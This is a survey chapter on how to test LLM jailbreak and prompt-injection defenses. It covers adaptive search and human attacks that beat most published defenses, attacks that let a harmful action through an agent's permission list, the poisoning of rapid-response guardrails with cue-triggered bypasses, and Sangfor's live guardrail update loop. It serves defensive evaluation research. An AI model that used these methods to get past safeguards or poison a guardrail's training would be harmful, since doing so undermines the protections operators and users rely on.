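Research on language models repeated some of the early mistakes with images. Many developers tested their defenses on fixed lists of known jailbreaks, or ran a general attack program on a small budget. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reexamined 12 such defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They used four kinds of attack:

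- Gradient attacks adapt the image method to text, but remain unreliable because text changes in whole words or word fragments.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model on its own successes and failures against the defense.
- Search has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, while a second model scores the results.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

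The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Attack success against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96% under automated search. Attacks on Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, succeeded every time. PIGuard, a separate filter, did better than most, with 71% of attacks succeeding. The automated search found many ways past the defenses without human guidance, which weakens the 2020 conclusion of Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

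The attacker's knowledge of the defense also affected the success rate. MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls, since those calls must have come from the material it read. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, attackers using search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time with it. A comparison could therefore produce a large false difference between defenses if only one defense's attacker were given a description of the defense.

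Nasr and colleagues say that their results are "not necessarily comparable across defenses". They followed each defense's original test procedure where they could, so a successful attack might mean getting a harmful answer, making a model print a set phrase, or making an agent misuse a tool. They also chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work. These choices suit a test of whether a defense can fail, because one successful attack is enough to show that it can. Ranking defenses requires using the same tasks, model, attacker knowledge and attack budget for all of them, and measuring how much each one helps.

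Nasr and colleagues also left out defenses that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, so the 12 they tested do not cover every available design. Their attacks would have failed against the omitted defenses in most of the chosen scenarios, though they work for only a limited set of tasks.

One part of the study comes closer to a ranking by using the same search against several defenses, on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with up to 800 queries per scenario. The table shows four of them. "Tasks done" is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed on the full benchmark.

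| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks done | GPT-5 Mini: attack success | GPT-5 Mini: tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74.2% | 75% | 72.2% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 75.3% | 47% | 76.3% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 72.2% | 75% | 77.3% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 39.2% | 49% | 53.6% |
| MELON | 89% | 57.7% | 71% | 66.0% |

PIGuard looks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent then completes only about half as many tasks as it does with no defense. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters' small advantage would remain at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Spotlighting, which uses special markers to set trusted text apart, barely protects Gemini 2.5 Pro but has the lowest attack success on GPT-5 Mini. Its lead over PIGuard on that model is one or two scenarios out of 80, and the results of a single search can vary a lot between runs. Even under fairly uniform conditions,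 the data do not support a single ranking of these defenses.

The results of the human competition are even harder to compare. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. This is poor evidence that the filter helped attackers, because shorter attacks earned more points and competitors who had already succeeded kept submitting new versions. The success rate depends on who took part and how long they continued, as well as on the defense.

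### A defense that held against one adaptive attack

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, a defense that checks each action an agent tries to take against a list of permitted actions. A language model writes the list and can widen it during a task, but ordinary program code enforces it. An attacker who has fooled the agent must still get the harmful action past this check.

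The researchers ran Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in three AgentDojo applications. They compared the benchmark's standard attack with their own, which presented a malicious action as routine and already approved to get the rule-writing model to permit it. The table gives averages over three runs. The last two columns show how many user tasks the agent completed under the standard attack.

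| Application | Attack success, no defense | With Progent, standard attack | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks done, no defense | Tasks done, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut attack success by a factor of about six, and the adaptive attack did not reverse the gain. The Progent paper had reported attack success rates of 0.5% to 4.2% under its own adaptive attacks, using a stronger model. A plausible reason for this resistance is that the attacker must either reach the goal through permitted actions or corrupt the rules, which may be harder than fooling a filter.

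However, the adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, and Croce and colleagues treat such a result as a sign that an attack needs more work. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. An attacker who chose the better attack for each application would average 4.8%, slightly more than either attack alone. The adaptive attack was also a single handwritten one, while Nasr and colleagues used a search that could revise its attempts hundreds of times. The gap between 4% and 90% therefore reflects different attackers as well as different defenses.

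Progent also made the agent much less useful. In the workspace application, the agent ignored every attack even without Progent, so adding it brought no security gain and halved the number of tasks the agent completed. The defended agent made about 15 times as many language-model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle, but they state these limits plainly and describe the result as preliminary.

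### Accounting for the attacker's effort

A single success rate says little without the budget behind it. For a language-model defense, let $q_i$ be the number of queries the attacker needs before the first success on harmful behavior $i$, counted as infinite if the attacker never succeeds. The share of the $N$ behaviors that still resist after $b$ queries is

$$R(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[q_i > b],$$

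where the bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. As $b$ grows, this curve can only fall or stay level. A tester can therefore show that a defense is weak after ten queries, but can never show that it is strong for good, since the next query or a better attacker might succeed.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar curve for images, with the size of the smallest successful change in place of the number of queries. Extra queries can only find smaller changes, which lowers the measured curve toward the true one. The paper also shows that curves for different defenses can cross, so a table that uses a single size would hide changes in their ranking. Under one measure of size, 17 defenses on CIFAR-10 moved at least five places as the permitted size varied.

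Attack success rates over a few attempts are also a poor guide to rates over many. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, against an adaptive attacker in coding tasks. The attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others or that later attempts repeated earlier failures, which the one-attempt rate alone could not have shown.

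An attack's success rate may level off only because the attacker has run out of new approaches. The search used by Nasr and colleagues usually made little progress after 100 to 200 queries. On 29 scenarios that human competitors also attempted, it succeeded in 69% after 800 queries. Together, the humans broke all 29. However, up to several hundred people attempted each scenario, while the search had one run.

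A comparison can also be unfair because the defended and undefended systems receive different amounts of search. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked seven safeguards on 100 harmful behaviors. They started each search against a defended model from the final prompts of the undefended search. This is realistic, since attackers can practice on an unprotected model, but the defended model faces more total search, so the undefended success rate is too low to be a fair baseline.

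The effect was large for one safeguard on Llama 2, an old model that refuses readily. The safeguard runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and returns a reply of the most common type. Attacks succeeded on 15% of behaviors without the safeguard and 50% with it, so it appeared to make the model less safe. Alotaibi and Ahmed then gave both systems the same prompts in one of the three repeated runs. The prompts that the attack had found against the safeguard succeeded 42% of the time on the undefended model and 53% on the defended one. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from stronger prompts, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

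Giving attackers equal numbers of queries does not make them equally effective either. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their tests on Vicuna, a less cautious model, with two automated attackers. One was a genetic search that recombined stock sentences and tried a median of 720 candidates per behavior. The other was a language model that read each reply and rewrote its prompt, and it tried only 24. The table's "either" column, calculated from their counts, includes every attempt on which at least one attacker succeeded. The last column includes harmless prompts that the model itself refused.

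| Safeguard | Genetic search | Language-model attacker | Either | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 76% | 8% |
| Instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 76% | 39% |
| Altered copies | 65% | 19% | 69% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 21% | 26% |

The guard model looks nearly perfect against the genetic search but barely useful against the language-model attacker. The instruction that encourages refusal is useless against the genetic search but is the best of the group against the language-model attacker. When the attacker can use both methods, the guard model is clearly the strongest defense, although attacks on it succeed 21% of the time, seven times the rate for the genetic search alone. It also refuses about three times as many harmless prompts as the undefended model, so even this comparison does not have matched operating points.

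To account for effort, a tester can fix the number of queries, the computation, the human hours and the attacker's knowledge in advance, and start every search from the same prompts. The undefended and frozen systems should get as much search as the others. The tester then runs every prompt found in any search on all the systems, so that none looks strong just because the search against it was unlucky. The report gives the full curve for each type of attacker and the combined result.

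The attack budget should cover the complete system as well as its parts. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined six safeguards, leaving out the guard model, and attacked the whole set on Vicuna. Tests of each safeguard separately had suggested that attacks would get past all six on 47% of behaviors, but they did so on 57%. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked all seven together on Llama 2 and had no successes in 300 attempts, which they report as no successful attack found within the budget, not as a success rate of zero. The same combination refused all 500 harmless prompts in their tests, so a program that refuses every prompt could match its results.

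## Attack experiments on defenses that keep updating

An attacker can beat a learning defense by finding a request that gets past its current version (evasion), or by sending data that the update procedure will collect, to influence what the next version learns. Testers only need to measure evasion on one version of a frozen defense, but for a learning defense they have to repeat the evasion test after updates and also attack the updates.

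### The re-attack test

A re-attack test measures evasion separately for each version:

1. Save a frozen copy of the defense after each update.
2. Train a new attacker against each copy, with the same budget and the same starting point for every copy.
3. Repeat the training with several random seeds that played no part in building the defense.
4. Do the same for several kinds of attacker, and report the highest success rate against each copy at a matched false-alarm rate.

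Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, ran this kind of test on detectors of social media information operations, which are coordinated campaigns, often by a state, that use accounts posing as ordinary users. The detectors read an account's posts one by one and decided whether to flag the account. The attackers were simulated accounts modeled on real ones from campaigns that Twitter had taken down. They chose the emotion, type and timing of each post, and a language model wrote the text.

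Tian and Rizoiu froze four detectors and trained fresh attackers against each one for 100 iterations, with five new seeds. Some attackers began as copies of real campaign accounts, some had already learned to attract reactions, and some had practiced evading a separate detector. The table gives the share of attackers' accounts that each detector missed, averaged over seeds.

| How the detector trained | Copies of real accounts | Attackers trained for reactions | Attackers trained for evasion | Worst case |
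|---|---|---|---|---|
| On archived campaigns only | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Against one type of adaptive attacker | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Against ten attackers in random order | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Against ten attackers, easiest first | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

New attackers did much better than old ones against the weaker detectors. In the worst case, the detector trained on archived campaigns missed 46% of accounts run by attackers from earlier training and 81% of accounts in the re-attack. The best detector's worst-case miss rate rose only from 16% to 23%.

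The results also show why testing with one kind of attacker is not enough. The second-row detector did slightly better than the third-row detector against attackers that had practiced evasion, because it had trained against that type. But against copies of real accounts, the second-row detector missed 64% and the third-row detector missed 37%, so a tester who used only the evasion-trained attackers would have picked the wrong detector.

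The last two detectors trained against the same ten attackers, so the gap between 0.37 and 0.23 is fairly good evidence that the order of training mattered. The larger gap to the first detector is partly due to extra training. False-alarm rates in a separate test were close but not matched, ranging from 10% to 13%. The four detectors came from four training methods, though, and are not successive versions of one defense. The "worst case" is the worst of three averages, so individual attackers may have done better. It is unclear how far results from simulated social media accounts apply to jailbreaks.

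### Why the attacker should be new

Some developers train an attacker and a defender against each other and then use the same attacker for the final test. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained an AI agent this way to resist prompt injection and then froze it. An attacker that could revise its injections during a task, but did not train further, succeeded 0.22% of the time, compared with 41.31% against the original agent. When they trained the attacker further against the frozen agent, its success rate peaked at 0.59%.

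That result is encouraging, but the attacker started from a saved checkpoint that had already trained alongside the agent. That training may have given the attacker useful experience, or it may have limited it to a few attacks that the agent had learned to resist. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that attacks became less diverse as attacker and defender trained together, although attack length explains part of the decline. An attacker without this earlier training avoids the problem, and a tester with enough resources can run both.

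In the *CoER* experiments, the number of attempts affected attack success more than further training did. Stored attackers from earlier in training succeeded 0.25% of the time with one attempt and 4.97% with eight. The eight-attempt rate is more relevant to an operator whose users can retry freely.

Training against an evolving attacker also does not replace testing against one. *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) alternated between improving prompts that attack an automated essay grader and improving prompts that detect such attacks. Over eight rounds, the share of attacks detected rose from 8% to 84%, while the share of harmless essays passed fell from 99% to 88%. But the test attacks came from 143 essays that students had submitted in an earlier course, so this was a replay test. *AEGIS* tested the evolved attacks against a separate, handwritten detection prompt. Neither test measures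 how often a new attacker would beat the final detection prompt.

### Trying every attack on every version

A re-attack test produces a set of successful attacks for each version. Running every set on every version adds little work and helps separate real improvement from forgetting, which happens when an update brings back a vulnerability that an earlier version had fixed. In this invented example, each cell is an attack success rate at the same false-alarm rate.

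| Attacks found against | Tested on version 1 | Tested on version 2 | Tested on version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| Version 2 | 30% | 25% | 5% |
| Version 3 | 35% | 12% | 32% |

Suppose the developers test each new version only by replaying the attacks used on the previous version. The attack success rate falls from 40% to 10% after the first update and from 25% to 5% after the second, so both updates look excellent.

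The diagonal shows how often fresh attackers succeeded. Their success rate fell from 40% to 25% after the first update, a real gain but only half as large as the replay suggested. After the second update, it rose to 32%. The top row shows why. Attacks found against version 1 had almost stopped working on version 2, but 30% of them work again on version 3. The attacks found against version 3 support this explanation, since they also work well on version 1 and poorly on version 2. The developers should go back to version 2 and find out what the second update undid.

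The table can also show that a search for attacks was too weak. If attacks found against earlier versions of the defense beat a later version more often than attacks found against that later version do, the tester should extend the search against the later version.

Forgetting can be expressed as one number. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the success rate on version $j$ of attacks found against version $k$, and let $K$ be the last version. For each older set of attacks, take the success rate on the last version and subtract the lowest rate that any version since $k$ has achieved. The average is

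$$F = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big(a_{k,K} - \min_{j \ge k} a_{k,j}\Big).$$

In the example, forgetting is 30 − 10 = 20 points for the attacks found against version 1 and 5 − 5 = 0 points for those found against version 2, so the average forgetting is 10 points.

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, used an equivalent formula for a small language model that kept learning while another model attacked it. The attacker played a user trying to make the model break the rules in its instructions, and changed its attacks as the model improved. The researchers divided 100 scenarios into five groups, saved a version of the model after each group, and tested every version on all five. Without learning, the model kept to its rules 27.2% of the time. With the best method for updating its weights, the final version kept to them 75.2% of the time, with 4.2 points of forgetting. That average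 includes scenarios the model had trained on. On groups they had not yet seen, the saved versions kept to the rules 61.2% of the time, which is a better guide to new attacks. When the model instead received past examples in its prompt, it forgot 8.9 points and finished at 24.1%, slightly worse than with no learning. None of these measures covers false alarms, so an operator would also need to know how the updated model treats ordinary users.

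Differences between cells in a table of attackers against defenders are often too small to interpret. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, tested attackers and defenders from three rounds in every combination. The defender was a search agent, a language model that looks up documents to answer questions, and the attacker added a forged document to its search results. Each cell gives the share of 100 questions that the agent answered correctly without relying on the forgery, so higher is better for the defender.

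| Attacker from | Defender from round 1 | Defender from round 2 | Defender from round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 22% | 20% | 28% |
| Round 2 | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| Round 3 | 21% | 18% | 23% |

Wang and colleagues point out that the attacker from round 3 did more damage than the one from round 1 against all three defenders, but the differences are 1, 2 and 5 points, and the standard error of each cell is about 4 points. The table shows no clear forgetting and no clear progress on either side. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would fall to about 1.3 points.

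### Queries, delays and what the attacker knows

Whether an attack succeeds against a learning defense depends on when the attacker acts as well as how. A tester therefore has to decide how many queries the attacker can send to each version of the defense, how long the defense takes to update, and whether the attacker knows it has changed.

Query limits vary widely between papers. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), an attacker that could see a jailbreak detector's suspicion score did better with each increase in its budget, succeeding on 11.11% of harmful goals after nine rounds of rewriting. *DARWIN* (2026) allows an attack program up to 60 queries per attack and lets it store what worked on earlier requests, but clears its memory whenever the target changes.

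It is not obvious whether an update to a learning defense counts as a new target. Suppose an attacker needs 300 queries to break any version, and the defense updates every 200. If each update makes the attacker start again, no attack ever succeeds. If what the attacker has learned carries over, the first attack succeeds after 300 queries. The same defense therefore looks perfect or weak depending on whether the test clears the attacker's memory at each update. Testers should run both versions, because clearing the memory reasonably models many separate attackers who each try briefly, while keeping it better models one persistent attacker.

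Testing frozen copies also misses one advantage of learning, which is that a live defense may collect the attacker's failed attempts and update before one succeeds. A second test with learning switched on can measure this. The tester then also needs to set the update delay to match deployment, including the time for labeling, training and the acceptance gate. A guardrail that waits for human review may go days without an update.

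Wang and colleagues measured attack success before and after each update. For each update, they described all the attacker's exposed strategies in the agent's instructions, along with the kinds of question on which each strategy worked. The attacker then developed new strategies against the updated agent. They counted an attack as successful if the agent relied on the forged document or refused to answer because that document conflicted with real ones.

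Across five models and three sets of questions, attacks succeeded on average 64.2% to 74.6% of the time before an update, depending on the round, and 60.5% to 64.9% after it. By the next round, the attacker had recovered 2.4 percentage points after the first update and 4.7 after the second. Testing a defense only right after an update therefore makes it look somewhat better than it is for most of the cycle. The same kind of disclosure worked much better against AuthChain, an existing attack that does not evolve, cutting its success rate from 55.7% to 37.5%.

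The results behind this average differ widely between models. On one set of questions, the first update cut attack success against GLM-5.1 from 69% to 16%, and it had barely risen again by the end. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, attack success stayed at 89%, because the agent was fooled less often after the update (7% instead of 24%) but refused to answer more often (82% instead of 65%). Its instructions were to refuse whenever documents clearly contradicted each other, so the attacker only had to create a contradiction. A different instruction might have changed these results more than the update did.

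The experiment generously assumes that the defender knows all of the attacker's strategies, which makes it a hard test for the attacker. A real operator learns only about the attacks that someone detects, so the experiment does not show how well a defense would do if it had to find the attacks itself. Retraining the agent on the same information might also have worked better than lengthening its prompt.

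Attackers can usually tell when a defense has changed because a prompt that used to work stops working, so a cautious tester should assume that attackers know about updates. If testers hide updates from the attacker, they should do so for every defense. Otherwise, the attacker's wasted queries on blocked prompts would favor the defense that updates more often.

### Poisoning the updates

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoning in the kind of rapid-response system that Peng and colleagues proposed, where a language model writes variants of each reported jailbreak for retraining the guardrail. The attacker could submit jailbreaks but could not alter the harmless training data or any labels. The researchers built their own copy of the system and trained its guardrail, Llama Guard 4, on 6,000 examples. At most 1% of these were poisoned, which required only 18 submissions.

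In one set of experiments, the attacker tried to make the guardrail block a chosen kind of harmless request. The poisoned guardrail blocked up to 100% of prompts in a targeted format, such as multiple-choice questions, compared with about 0% without poisoning. When the attacker targeted an academic subject, the guardrail blocked an average of 77.8% of questions on that subject but 4.7% of questions on others. An attacker could use this to disrupt a service for one profession, or to pressure the operator into raising the blocking threshold for everyone.

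In other experiments, the attacker tried to get harmful requests past the guardrail by including a particular cue in them. The poisoned guardrail missed up to 96% of plain harmful requests with the cue, but the results for jailbreaks varied widely. With a different cue, the guardrail missed 73% of plain harmful requests but none of the jailbreaks written in a cipher.

An ordinary acceptance gate could pass a guardrail like this. If law questions make up 0.5% of harmless requests, blocking all of them raises the overall false-alarm rate by only half a percentage point. Harmful requests with the attacker's cue probably don't appear in the gate set.

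Huang and colleagues tried two protections. The first, a language model that screened submissions, missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The second replaced the model that writes variants with MetaSecAlign, which resists prompt injection, and false alarms on law questions fell from 98% to 0%. However, the poisoned submissions followed fixed templates, and the researchers expect an attacker who adapts to the protections to do better. MetaSecAlign's poor performance against the automated search by Nasr and colleagues supports this.

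A web application firewall inspects what visitors send to a website. *WAPP* (2026) describes one that learns what normal input looks like in each field and blocks everything else. The researchers tested it on controlled applications, not with real visitors. With clean training data, the firewall blocked all ten test attacks on a login field. When 0.2% of the data was poisoned, roughly two of about 1,000 records, about 17% of attacks got through. At 0.5%, or roughly five records, half of them did, and at 1% all of them did. The firewall still accepted all 15 legitimate test inputs, so an operator who watched only for false alarms would not have noticed the poisoning.

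The researchers then filtered the training data using signals such as the number of different sources behind an input. On a separate dataset, a combined score for resistance to poisoning rose from 53% to 90%, and the share of attacks admitted fell from 34.9% to 9.1%. The full defense blocked every attack on the login field and on a comment field, even with 10% of the data poisoned. But it also blocked 80% of legitimate inputs on the login field and 100% on the comment field. The main cause was the rule that protected best against poisoning, which allows a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of past inputs. If defenses were compared only on resistance to poisoning, this firewall would rank first even though it is unusable.

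### Poisoning in a fair comparison

Every comparison that includes a learning defense needs a test with poisoned data. The tester runs each defense on the clean stream and again on a copy in which an attacker controls a small share of the data, such as 0.2% or 1%. The attacker has the same budget against each defense, designs the poison for that defense, and can change only what a real user could. The tester then compares the two versions of each defense on overall accuracy, on the kinds of harmless request the attacker targeted, and on harmful requests that contain the attacker's cue.

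Poisoning the stream does not affect a frozen defense that does not learn from it, and a test on clean data alone would hide this advantage. A defense that is retrained once on the stream and then frozen must also be tested on the poisoned stream, because it learns from the same data.

Human review of the training data can stop some poisoning, but the time it takes should count toward the tuning budget. In Huang and colleagues' setup, each update involves 3,000 synthetic attacks, which would take one reviewer 25 hours at 30 seconds each. Checking only the original submissions is faster but less safe, because the poisoned submissions were still working jailbreaks and would have looked like legitimate training data. If only one of two defenses gets this review, the tester can give the other the same number of hours or publish results for both without human review. Review also delays the update,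 and attacks that already work keep working in the meantime.

### Worst case or time to repair

Researchers disagree about which result should decide a comparison. Robustness researchers want to know how often the strongest available attacker succeeds, while advocates of rapid response care more about how long a vulnerability lasts and how many attacks succeed before developers fix it.

Worst-case scoring makes the most sense when a single success can do irreversible harm. If a jailbreak produces working instructions for a biological weapon, the attacker still has them even if developers repair the defense an hour later. The relevant threat is a few capable and patient attackers. They may also keep a working jailbreak secret, and developers can't repair a flaw they don't know about.

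Rapid response is a better fit when harm grows with the number of successful attacks, as with spam or small-scale fraud, when most attackers copy published techniques, and when operators notice breaches quickly. RapidResponseBench showed that one example of a published technique can be enough to block most copies of it. Strong attackers usually succeed against many current defenses, so worst-case scores barely distinguish between those defenses. The scores also don't reflect whether a developer closes a hole within an hour or leaves it open for months.

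The two approaches can rank the same defenses differently. Suppose an attacker needs an average time $T$ to break a version of a defense, developers need an average time $R$ after the first breach to repair it, and the attacker must then start again. The defense is open to attack for a share $R/(T+R)$ of the time. In this invented example, one defense is hard to break but slow to repair, and the other is easy to break but quick to repair.

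| | Time to break | Time to repair | Breaks per year | Days open per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, slow to repair | 60 days | 20 days | about 5 | 91 |
| Weak, fast to repair | 2 days | 4 hours | about 168 | 28 |

An operator who fears a single catastrophic answer should choose the strong defense, because it gives attackers about 5 openings a year instead of 168. But the weak defense is open for less than a third as many days, so it is the better choice for an operator who wants to limit total fraud.

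Repair times are easy to understate. Repair time has to be measured from the first successful attack, not from when someone reports it, and an attack that nobody detects has no repair time. In a test, the tester knows when each breach happened and doesn't need to rely on the defense's own records. The measurement should end only when a re-attack test shows that close variants also fail, since blocking one exact prompt does not fix the underlying weakness.

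Testers can measure how long a defense takes to break in the same experiments that measure its worst case. Tian and Rizoiu recorded how many training iterations each fresh attacker needed before a detector missed more than half of its accounts. Attackers needed between 14 and 41 iterations against the detector trained on archived campaigns. Two of the three kinds of attacker needed 72 and 81 against the detector trained on ten attackers in random order, and no attacker reached that point within 100 iterations against the best detector. These figures come from validation data, which probably explains why that second detector missed fewer than half of the same two attackers' accounts in the final test. A developer who could update the weakest detector before an attacker completed 14 iterations might keep it useful, provided that each update forced the attacker to start over.

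## Evidence from live deployment

In practice, repair time depends partly on steps that laboratory tests leave out, such as noticing the attack and approving the new version. The fullest public account of a learning defense in live use comes from the Chinese security company Sangfor. Ming and colleagues describe how its guardrail, a classifier with 1.7 billion weights, changed while screening customers' traffic from April to June 2026.

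### Sangfor's update loop

Each update starts with Sangfor's security team, which collects new attack techniques from customer feedback, its own exercises, research papers and online forums. The team learns of new kinds of harmful content mostly from customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting through. A program also searches for new kinds of harmful content by measuring how far each conversation is in meaning from its ten nearest neighbors in the training data. It groups the most distant conversations and sends any group of 30 or more to the team. Once the team confirms a threat, it writes a description and supplies at least 30 examples.

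The remaining steps are automatic:

1. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new kind of content, the harmless half consists of near misses, such as a warning against gambling.
2. After checking the labels, the system has the current guardrail judge each example eight times. It keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, and a sample of the rest.
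3. The system trains a new guardrail from the base model, using everything it has kept from all rounds so far.
4. The candidate passes the acceptance gate if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and no more than 5 points lower on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new data. Otherwise, a failed candidate gets an extra stage of reinforcement learning. After a second failure, the security team takes over.

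An update takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the extra stage, and about 2 of those hours are human work. The same job took Sangfor 40 to 90 hours by hand. These figures exclude the time before anyone noticed the threat, so they understate how long customers were exposed.

Sangfor faced 15 new threats in this period. The loop resolved 14. It failed twice on the last, an attack in a language with little training data, and the security team took over. With only 15 cases, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 68% to nearly 100%.

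The table gives the F1 scores that Ming and colleagues report for six of the 15 threats. They call these six representative. "Best fixed" is the highest score among eight released guardrails that did not learn during the test, so it can come from a different guardrail in each row.

| Threat | Sangfor, before its update | Sangfor, after its update | Sangfor, final version | Best fixed | AdaptiveGuard |
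|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| False claims about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 27.1 | 18.8 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 88.8 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 86.6 | 94.5 |
| Requests written as equations | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 78.4 | 92.5 |

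The guardrail learned each new threat, and no update lowered its score on an earlier threat by more than a point. The gate would have allowed much larger drops, because it compares each candidate only with the previous version, so the score on a threat could fall by 5 points in every round.

### Auditing Sangfor's comparison

The fixed guardrails never saw training data for the new threats, so their results mostly show the value of having that data. Some of them also follow different rules on false claims about territory. One test item, for example, asks about hot pot in Chongqing as if the city belonged to South Korea. Sangfor's harm categories reflect the content rules where it operates, and Llama Guard probably scored 0.9 because its rules don't cover such statements, not because it failed to understand them.

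AdaptiveGuard is the only rival that also learns. On four threats, its detector flagged 20% to 60% of the generated examples as unusual, but Ming and colleagues let it train on all of them. It used LoRA, a lighter form of training, while Sangfor retrained all the weights. Sangfor's final version leads by an average of 5.6 points on these four threats. On the other two, false claims about territory and dangerous safety advice, AdaptiveGuard's detector flagged nothing, so it learned nothing and trails by an average of 55 points. Failing to notice a threat is a real weakness in a defense that learns. But Sangfor's loop had a security team to confirm threats and AdaptiveGuard's did not, so the team may account for as much of the 55-point lead as the software does.

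Ming and colleagues also repeated the six rounds with three other base models. The largest, with 8 billion weights, scored 20.3 on false claims about territory after training on Sangfor's original data and 99.5 after the six rounds. This is good evidence that the new data caused the improvement and that a larger frozen model is no substitute for new data.

It is less clear that learning in rounds improved the final guardrail. Each version starts from the base model and trains on all the data kept so far, so the last one is close to a defense retrained once and then frozen. The main benefit of continual updates is earlier protection. Measuring this benefit would require counts of successful attacks in live traffic before and after each update, which Ming and colleagues don't report.

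The gate also seems to have used the same test sets as the published results. Ming and colleagues name no separate gate set, and they write that the extra training stage lifted the classical-Chinese score from 92.65 to 96.65, "past the deploy bar". The published test score is also 96.65. They don't give a full count of rejected candidates, but two of the six reported rounds needed the extra stage, and one of the other nine threats failed twice. Selection bias is unlikely to explain gains of 11 to 74 points, but it could matter for a candidate that barely clears the bar.

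Another problem is how Sangfor chose the test items. Ming and colleagues describe the six main test sets as harmful requests that the guardrail let through and harmless ones that it wrongly flagged, plus some harmless requests written by the security team. That description can't fit every item, because the original version of the guardrail already caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play requests. But a test set weighted toward an old version's mistakes makes that version look worse than it was on ordinary traffic and exaggerates the improvement.

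F1 scores also don't show which kind of error changed. On the role-play set, the updated guardrail caught 97.7% of harmful requests, almost the same share as the original. Its false-alarm rate fell from 66.9% to 1.7%, so nearly all the improvement came from blocking fewer harmless requests. Ming and colleagues report both rates for only two threats and do not compare the guardrails at matched false-alarm rates.

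Ming and colleagues checked whether the results depend on Sangfor's own traffic by reproducing a published attack for each of the three jailbreak techniques. The resulting test sets contain only harmful requests, so readers can convert each F1 score into a detection rate.

| Published attack | Original version | Final version | Best fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-BOS (classical Chinese) | 60% | 89% | 66% |
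| DeepInception (role-play) | 70% | 94% | 96% |
| LogicBreak (formal logic) | 56% | 86% | 84% |

Sangfor's guardrail improved on all three attacks, so it learned more than patterns specific to its own traffic. But it beat the best fixed guardrail by a large margin only on classical Chinese, and a fixed model with only 0.6 billion weights did slightly better than it on DeepInception.

Ming and colleagues also tracked six general benchmarks. Between the original and final versions, five scores rose and the sixth fell by 0.2 points. They released all nine test sets and disclosed the threat that the loop failed to eliminate. However, they do not describe any attack optimized against the final version. Such attacks have often broken guardrails that scored well on fixed tests, so these results are evidence that the defense learns quickly but not that it is robust.

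### Randomly assigned attackers

Defenses are hard to compare in live deployment, partly because different defenses attract different attackers. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by randomly assigning human attackers to defenses. The paper comes from Lakera, a security company that runs an online game where players try to get an LLM to reveal a password.

For about five weeks in late 2024, the game gave each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks: open-ended chat, summarizing text, or conversation limited to one topic. After two easier levels, players faced three defenses in random order: a word filter, a second LLM call that checked for leaks, and a long defensive instruction. The last level combined all three. The experiment collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players.

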